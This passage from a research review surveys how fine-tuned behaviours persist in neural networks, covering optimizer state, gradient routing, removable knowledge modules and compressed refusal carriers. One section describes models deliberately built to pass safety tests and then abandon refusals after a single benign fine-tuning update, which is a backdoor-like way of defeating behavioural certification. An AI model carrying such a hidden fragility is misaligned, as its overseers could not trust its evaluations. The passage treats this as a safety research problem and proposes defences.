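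All of this evidence comes from one preprint. The language models had at most 1.1 billion parameters, and the main experiments trained adapters rather than full sets of weights. The main comparisons covered only four to 16 further updates, whereas fine-tuning often takes hundreds or thousands. In Llama, the effects appeared in probabilities and internal activations but not in the generated text.

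### Step sizes and the loss of an established preference

A study of much smaller networks comes closer to testing persistence, and it points to the other moment. Takahashi (2026), in *Matched Specialization, Different Adaptation*, trained networks to reconstruct two signals, A and B, after squeezing both through a code of just two numbers. A network can't keep both signals accurately, so it comes to favour one. If D_A and D_B are the reconstruction errors, its preference for A is

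s = (D_B − D_A) / (D_A + D_B)

With errors of about 0.40 and 0.81, s is about 0.34.

Takahashi produced this preference either by making the favoured signal clearer to the network or by weighting errors on that signal more heavily. Both kinds of network ended with nearly the same preference and nearly the same errors. Both then received ten updates that favoured the other signal. The preference reversed in 67.5% of the networks trained with the clearer signal and in none of those trained with the heavier error weighting.

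To find out why, Takahashi swapped parts of the optimizer state between paired networks before the ten updates, without changing the weights. The table shows how much more of the preference the clear-view networks lost.

| Optimizer state at the start of the ten updates | Extra loss in clear-view networks |
|---|---|
| Their own | 0.197 |
| First moments exchanged | 0.198 |
| Second moments exchanged | −0.127 |
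| Both moments reset | 0.010 |

Swapping the second moments reversed the result, so the networks that had kept their preference now lost more of it. The clear-view networks had smaller second moments, which give larger steps because the optimizer divides by their square root. If the first moment is 0.01, a second moment of 0.0001 gives a ratio of 0.01/√0.0001 = 1, while one of 0.0004 gives 0.5, so the weight moves half as far. But average step size explained only part of the difference, and the pattern of large and small values across the weights also mattered.

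In another set of runs, the effect came mostly from the first layer. Exchanging only that layer's second moments cut the extra loss from 0.191 to 0.012, although they made up only 5.9% of the second moment's total. Exchanging those of the output layers, which made up 66.2%, left the extra loss unchanged.

This is a good match for the two-by-two test. The behaviour already exists, the exchange leaves every output unchanged, and one block of numbers then affects how much of the behaviour survives. However, it affects only how fast the behaviour is lost. After 500 updates of the same opposing training, the two kinds of network had almost equal preferences. The result also depended on the settings. When Takahashi made the second moment decay faster, keeping 90% at each update, resetting the optimizer increased the difference between the networks. The networks are also small, with 32 units in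 their largest layer, so the finding may not carry over to language models.

The two studies probably disagree about which moment matters because Xu's runs differed for only a few updates, while Takahashi's differed for 500. A few updates can change the first moment, which records the direction of recent gradients, and 500 are enough to have a lasting effect on the second moment.

### When only the weights remain

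Optimizer state can shape later behaviour only if later training uses it. Developers who release a model usually publish only the weights, and *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) describes importing a model without its Adam moments as common practice. Anyone who fine-tunes such a model starts with an empty optimizer, so the original optimizer state cannot affect whether the model's refusals or dose warnings last. A developer can also remove this influence by resetting the optimizer between stages of training.

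The weights can also retain effects of earlier training that don't show in present behaviour. Takahashi's networks still differed slightly after a reset, and the difference grew for a while before it faded. *Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction* (2026) studied networks that generalise long after they have memorised their training data. It combined weights from two training runs and continued training with either a fresh optimizer or the optimizer moments from one of the runs. The choice of optimizer state did not affect which run's solution the combined network inherited.

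Two networks can also have different weights but the same present behaviour. Suppose each network multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂. One has w₁ = w₂ = 1, and the other has w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1. Both multiply the input by 1 overall, so they give the same output for every input. Both networks then take one gradient step of size 0.1 on the same example. If the error rises by 1 for each unit increase in the product w₁w₂, the gradient for w₁ is w₂, and the gradient for w₂ is w₁.

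| | Before the update | After the update | Product after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| First network | w₁ = 1, w₂ = 1 | w₁ = 0.9, w₂ = 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Second network | w₁ = 10, w₂ = 0.1 | w₁ = 9.99, w₂ = −0.9 | −8.99 |

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this result in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*. Under mild conditions, for any set of forbidden answers and any set of further training data, there can be two networks with identical outputs, one of which gives a forbidden answer after a single update on those data. No amount of questioning before the update can tell them apart. The proof changes only two neighbouring weight matrices, so a small component can determine how a network behaves after an update while leaving its present behaviour unchanged. But someone has to choose the matrices with a particular update in mind.

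The researchers then trained language models to behave in roughly this way. On a set of harmful requests, an altered version of Llama-3.2-3B gave safe replies 95.4% of the time, close to the original's 97.5%. After one update on 32 harmless everyday instructions, the altered model's rate was 8.5% and the original's was 97.3%. After one update on school mathematics instead, the altered model still gave safe replies 92.3% of the time. When the researchers tried to build models that would fail after an update step a tenth as large, the models were either visibly unsafe from the start or barely affected by the update.

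Bakman and colleagues don't claim that such extreme fragility arises in ordinary training, and a milder experiment suggests that it doesn't always occur. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* rewrote a language model's weights without changing its function, then continued training with the optimizer state converted to match. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, ended at 23.96, compared with 23.91 without the rewrite. The outputs of the language models in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* also didn't match exactly, so a wide enough set of questions might have revealed the difference. However, a developer could train a model to pass any particular set.

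A good score on a test of outputs is therefore evidence about the current model, but can't guarantee how it will behave after the next update. Bakman and colleagues conclude that certification has to examine the weights, the update rule or the behaviour after an update. The last is the easiest to try. A developer could fine-tune a spare copy of the model and repeat the safety tests on it, using several kinds of data, since the altered Llama would have passed if fine-tuned only on mathematics. If the real training will continue with a saved optimizer state, the developer should run the trial with both that state and a fresh one, as Takahashi suggests. A difference between the results would show that the saved state was affecting what the model kept.

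## Can training confine a behaviour to a component chosen in advance?

Earlier sections described searches of a finished network for a component that training might never have created. A developer can instead choose the component first and train the network to confine a behaviour to it. The developer then knows which component to target when removing the behaviour later.

Fine-tuning with a low-rank adapter already confines what is learned to a component chosen in advance. This is harder in pretraining, because one network has to learn grammar, arithmetic and virology from the same mixture of text. Researchers have therefore developed ways to control which weights each text can update.

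### Masking the gradient

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, left the network's forward calculation alone and changed only the backward pass. They multiply the gradient at chosen activations by a mask m, usually 0 or 1, which depends on the training text. To do so, they replace an activation a with

m·a + (1 − m)·stop(a)

where stop(a) has the same value as a but passes no gradient back. The two terms always add up to a, so the output doesn't change, but the gradient that reaches the weights behind a is m times its usual size.

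Suppose a network's output is w₁ + w₂, both weights start at 0, and a fact about viruses requires an output of 1. In ordinary training, both weights receive the same gradient and each ends at 0.5, so deleting w₂ leaves half of what the network learned. If a mask blocks the gradient to w₁ whenever the text is about viruses, w₂ alone rises to 1, and deleting it removes all of what the network learned.

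In one test, Cloud and colleagues trained a 303-million-parameter language model and masked the gradients for one word, "California", so that in layers 6 to 18 those gradients passed through only one dimension of the residual stream. After training, the words most closely aligned with that dimension included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the researchers had not masked the gradients for those words.

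The researchers also confined behaviours in a small agent that moved around a grid and could finish on a diamond or a ghost. The agent had a separate expert module for each. When the researchers could see which one it had reached, only the matching expert learned from the episode. With 5% of squares labelled in this way, the diamond expert did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as many labels. An agent trained on rewards alone learned to avoid ghosts when the researchers could see where it finished, and to head for nearby ghosts when they couldn't.

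Deleting the chosen component can still damage the rest of the network. In a model with 700 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues sent the gradients for 20 words such as "virus" and "vaccine" to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the prediction error by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. They then trained the model on ordinary text for 32 steps, and briefly on two virology documents to see whether the knowledge would return. The remaining increases were 0.18 for virology and 0.03 for ordinary text, so the removal was selective only after this retraining.

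### Why unlabelled text can end up in the same place

A developer who can label the unwanted text can also leave it out of training. This *data filtering* is the usual standard for removal, because the network never learns from the text that is removed. But a filter misses some documents, and the network learns from those in the ordinary way.

Cloud and colleagues trained small models on children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned trees or forests, and tried to remove the ability to predict those stories. When they had labelled only some of the forest stories, gradient routing removed more of the ability than filtering did. With complete labels, filtering made the ability hardest to relearn.

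The proposed explanation for this advantage is *absorption*. Suppose predicting a word correctly requires 10 units of evidence and, after training on labelled forest stories, the designated neurons already supply 8. An unlabelled forest story can update every weight, but only 2 units of error remain to correct, so training pushes the general weights less strongly to learn the same thing.

A rival design failed, as this explanation predicts. It gave each layer one MLP for labelled forest stories and another for everything else, and only one ran at a time. The forest MLP was inactive on unlabelled forest stories, so it couldn't reduce the error on them, and the other MLP had to learn them. Removing the forest MLP made the model worse at predicting forest stories only when every forest story was labelled.

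### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) describe an improved version, *selective gradient masking*, in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They set aside one attention head and 64 MLP neurons in every layer for the unwanted subject. They then sort the training text into three groups and treat each differently.

| Training text | Weights used to compute the output | Weights that learn |
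|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the unwanted subject | All | Designated weights only |
| Labelled as other material | General weights only | General weights only |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

After training, the developer sets the designated weights to zero. The rule for other material prepares the network for this deletion, because it requires the general weights to work without the designated ones.

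Shilov and colleagues changed where the mask acts. The 2024 method blocks the gradient at an activation, which also stops it from reaching earlier layers and disturbs the training of weights that were supposed to learn. It also leaves some general weights unprotected, because the matrices that write a layer's output still receive updates. The newer method computes every gradient normally and then discards those for the general weights.

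One experiment measured how much unlabelled material escapes into the general weights by training small models on stories in English and Spanish, then trying to remove the Spanish. In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, had no label. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on all the English but only 965,000 Spanish tokens. The *leakage* was therefore 965,000 divided by 144 million, or about 0.7%. With filtering, leakage is 100% by definition, because a model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, though all of these models are tiny.

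Measurements of the gradients partly support absorption. With no masks applied, Spanish text changed the designated weights much more than English text did. But the general weights received updates of similar size from both languages, so the size of the updates can't fully explain the low leakage. Shilov and colleagues suspect that the direction of the updates matters too.

### How much training brings the knowledge back?

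For a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. They compared masking with a weak filter, which left out articles classified as biology, and a strict one, which also left out medicine, chemistry and the environment. They also applied RMU, the unlearning method described earlier, to a finished model.

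They then ran a relearning test, training every weight on text that was half biology until the model predicted biology text as well as a model trained on all of Wikipedia.

| Method | Training steps needed | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| RMU after training | 50 | 13 million |

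The filtered models are the baseline because they had learned little or no biology. The masked model was trained on all the biology articles, yet after the deletion it took as long to relearn the subject as the strictly filtered one. This is strong evidence that most of the knowledge had been in the designated weights, and that RMU had mainly suppressed it.

The masked model's small lead over the weakly filtered model is less convincing, because the masked model was slightly worse at general text, which could slow any learning. Shilov and colleagues also compared it with a weakly filtered model whose training they had stopped early, so that both were equally good at general text. These two models relearned biology at the same rate in the later stages.

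Filtering doesn't set an upper limit on resistance to relearning either. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of pretraining and also trained the model at intervals to predict such text badly. A one-billion-parameter model then needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical research to match an unfiltered model as it did after filtering alone. Their method doesn't assign the knowledge to any component. The result also shows that a network can learn a subject more slowly than one that never studied it, so slow relearning isn't always a sign that the knowledge was cleanly erased.

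### The cost to other knowledge

Shilov and colleagues expressed the performance lost to masking as wasted training compute. They fitted a curve to ordinary models of different sizes, showing how error falls as compute rises, and used it to estimate how much compute an ordinary model would need to match the masked one. On general subjects such as history and geography, masking wasted 5 to 6% of the compute. Filtering produced a gain equivalent to 10 to 15% of the compute, because the training time that would have gone to biology went to other subjects.

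Masking caused a 38% loss on medicine, chemistry and the environment, compared with 7% for the weak filter and 67% for the strict filter. Some of the loss from masking may be unavoidable, since knowing biology helps with medicine.

Masking also made the full model worse at biology, which matters if a developer wants to offer that model to trusted users. Before the deletion, the masked model was only as good at biology as an ordinary model trained with 85% less compute. Allowing biology text to update a few more of the shared weights greatly reduced this gap, and the deletion still removed much of the biology knowledge.

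### Modules that switch on and off

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the approach to several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), came from the technology company AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. It adds a small MLP module to every layer for each sensitive subject, alongside a large core MLP. The layer's output is

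h_out = Σ mᵢEᵢ(h_in)

where Eᵢ is a module and mᵢ is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on. Nothing in the network chooses the modules, because the developer sets the switches according to the label on the text.

When the network trains on virology, the core and the virology module both run. The module always learns, and the core learns with a fixed probability, which was 50% in the main experiment. This lets the core learn some virology, but it improves performance when the module is on. When the network trains on general text, the core always learns. A fifth of the time, a randomly chosen module also runs and learns, so that the core works well whether modules are on or off.

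Each set of weights has its own optimizer, so leftover momentum can't move a set that should stay unchanged.

The researchers wanted one GRAM model to match several models trained separately on filtered data. They scored each model by its *compute ratio*, which is 0.6 if the model predicts text on a topic as well as an ordinary model did 60% of the way through training. On children's stories, the topics that were kept averaged 0.95 with GRAM and 0.96 with filtering. When only the module for "Alien Encounters" was on, GRAM scored 0.61 on stories about deadlines, and a model trained without any stories labelled with that topic scored 0.65. Filtered models score above zero on topics they weren't trained on because other stories teach much of the same language.

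Roland and colleagues then trained models with 800 million parameters on web text, computer code and scientific papers, plus four additional subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. They report that switching a module off removed knowledge of its subject nearly as well as filtering did, and that general performance stayed close to that of an ordinary model. Further training on the removed subject restored little of this knowledge after GRAM or filtering, but almost all of it after MaxEnt, an unlearning method applied to a finished model. That further training used only about half a million tokens, compared with 92 million in the Wikipedia test, and the researchers expect more training to restore some of the knowledge even in filtered models.

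Low-rank adapters did about as well as GRAM in this comparison. The researchers trained a base model without the sensitive subjects and then added an adapter for each one, so masking during pretraining isn't the only way to build a removable component. GRAM did better when several modules were on together, because adding up the adapters made performance worse on every subject. Removal also worked better with GRAM than with adapters or filtering when half the text had no labels. The researchers kept all the modules on for unlabelled text so that the relevant one could learn from it.

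The results held for models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Removal had a larger effect on larger models when measured by compute ratio, but in absolute terms these models were still better at the removed subjects than smaller ones.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* adds that nobody has tested GRAM at the scale of the most advanced models or used it in Claude. The tests measured only how well the models predicted text, which may be a poor guide to whether they could help someone carry out a harmful task. Some sensitive knowledge may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly. Roland and colleagues leave open how to train a GRAM model to follow instructions, so they can't yet say whether the separation would last through the usual training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant.

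### Moving knowledge after pretraining

Selective gradient masking and GRAM require a new pretraining run. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead try to move knowledge already spread through a finished model. They use *mixture-of-experts* models, in which each layer contains many small MLPs called experts and a router sends each token to a few of them.

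Their method, REX, first counts how often the router chooses each expert for hazardous text and for ordinary text. An expert that handles 30% of hazardous tokens and 5% of ordinary ones ranks above one that handles 60% and 58%, because the router chooses the second almost equally often for both. The researchers copy the highest-ranked experts, weaken the originals, and continue training. Hazardous text can update only the new experts. Ordinary text runs without them and updates only the original ones, so training no longer reinforces the hazardous knowledge in the originals, and it fades. The researchers then delete the new experts and apply RMU lightly to suppress the hazardous knowledge that remains.

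In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, deleting the experts lowered accuracy on hazardous biology questions by 48.4 percentage points and changed accuracy on general knowledge questions by less than 3 points. After further training on 250 million tokens, accuracy on the biology questions rose from 32.4% to 42.8%. With the best competing unlearning method, it rose from 44.1% to 78.3%, close to the original model's 83.2%.

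This is a good result on a much larger model than those in the masking experiments, but the test may overstate the protection. In Jin and colleagues' procedure, the developer reattaches the new experts before the further training and deletes them again afterwards, so any hazardous knowledge that returns can collect in those experts and be deleted with them. Someone who fine-tuned the released model wouldn't have the experts, so the knowledge might return faster. Training a copy without them would show how much of the protection depends on them.

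### Lasting removal and lasting behaviour

These experiments show that training can build a component that determines whether a network has certain knowledge, and that after the component is removed, the knowledge can stay absent through a good deal of further training. They don't show that ordinary training creates such components. Every method here works by preventing text from updating weights it would otherwise change. Masking wastes compute, which suggests that networks learn more efficiently when they can share weights between subjects.

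They also don't test what makes a behaviour last, because deleting a module removes the knowledge at once. GRAM would make this test fairly easy. A developer could train the dose warning into its own module, switch the module off during the programming exercises so that they couldn't change it, then switch it back on. If the warning survived better than in an ordinary network given the same exercises, the module would have protected it. The warning might not survive better, because the exercises would still change the core, and the module could then receive inputs it wasn't trained to handle.

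### Compressing a fine-tuned behaviour

Lin, He and colleagues (2026), in *Crafting Reversible SFT Behaviors in Large Language Models*, begin with an ordinary fine-tuned model, which allows a more direct comparison between built and natural structure. If ΔW is the change that fine-tuning made to a weight matrix, they use

W = W_base + M ⊙ ΔW

where M is a mask of zeros and ones and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Each row and each column of the matrix has a switch, and an entry of M is 1 only if both its switches are on. With two rows and two columns on in a 4 × 4 matrix, fine-tuning can affect 4 of the 16 weights. Training turns off as many switches as it can while keeping the error on the fine-tuning task below a set limit, and adjusts ΔW at the same time. Lin and colleagues call the part that remains the *carrier*.

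They tested three behaviours in four chat models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. For each model, they also trained a short sequence of input vectors that pushes the carrier's activations back towards those of the base model without changing the weights.

| Behaviour | Share of mask off | Ordinary fine-tuning | Carrier only | Carrier with reversing input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "I don't know" | 38–78% | 100% | 97.5–100% | 0–1% |
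| Refusing harmful requests | 59–84% | 94–100% | 88.5–98% | 37–74.5% |
| Shakespearean style (score out of 5) | 30–55% | 0.79–1.75 | 0.26–1.18 | 0.005–0.07 |

The fixed answer and the refusals survived compression well, but much of the style was lost even though its carriers were the largest. The refusal figures with the reversing input should also be compared with those for the base models, which already refused 25.5 to 76.5% of harmful requests.

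Lin and colleagues describe the carrier as necessary by construction. This is true by definition, since every weight outside the carrier has its original value and removing the carrier restores the base model exactly. The developer chooses the rules for finding the carrier, but not its position. The carrier takes up 16 to 70% of the mask, which makes it far larger than a single direction or neuron.

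Their result on ordinary fine-tuning is more informative. When they trained only the mask and left ΔW as fine-tuning had made it, they could switch off much less of it. Training the weights as well made the mask 2.4 to 2.9 times as sparse. So fine-tuning hadn't left the behaviour in its most compact form, and further training had to concentrate it. In all six comparisons, models with a carrier also came closer to the base model under the reversing input than ordinary fine-tuned models did.

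Concentrating a behaviour has a disadvantage when the developer wants to keep it. Lin and colleagues warn that compressing refusal into a small part of the network makes it easier to attack, and they suggest leaving safety training spread across the network or not releasing the compressed model. Their main experiments don't include further training, so we don't know whether compressed refusal would also fade faster during such training.

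### Separating permanent from temporary information

Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LifeFuse-Mem*, tried to build persistence into the design. Their method works on an online memory, a small matrix attached to some of the attention layers, which the model updates as it reads. The model's weights stay fixed during use. They wanted to stop temporary instructions from overwriting permanent ones. For example, a user might tell an AI agent always to ask before taking outside actions, then let it skip this step during one test.

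The memory matrix has eight rows, four *plastic* and four *stable*. Any text can change the plastic rows, but a token's effect on the stable rows is proportional to a weight ρ between 0 and 1, which a router assigns. During training, the router receives labels that mark each piece of information as permanent or temporary.

In the main test, the model read some permanent facts and then conflicting temporary ones. *Retention* is the share of permanent facts that the model answered correctly after reading them and still answered correctly after reading the temporary ones. The table compares the full method with δ-Mem, the memory system it builds on, and with versions of the method that lack one part.

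| Method | Qwen3-4B | SmolLM3-3B |
|---|---|---|
| δ-Mem | 57.72% | 60.27% |
| LifeFuse-Mem | 63.71% | 69.39% |
| Without labels for the router | 58.68% | 59.45% |
| Without stable rows | 62.79% | 68.47% |

Without the labels, almost all of the improvement disappeared. Removing the stable rows lowered the result by only about one percentage point, so the component reserved for permanent information did little to retain that information.

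The way the model answers may explain why. For questions about permanent facts, Zhao and colleagues combine two answers. One, weighted 70%, uses a copy of the whole memory saved before the temporary facts arrive. The other, weighted 30%, uses a version with only the stable rows restored. Much of the protection therefore comes from keeping a backup and choosing when to use it.

The test may also be weak evidence about memory of any kind. After both stages, every system answered only about 20% of the questions about permanent facts correctly. Where the facts conflicted, the model chose among five answers, so guessing would also give 20%. Many of the "retained" facts may have been lucky guesses that the model repeated, and consulting a saved copy of its earlier memory would make such repetition more likely.
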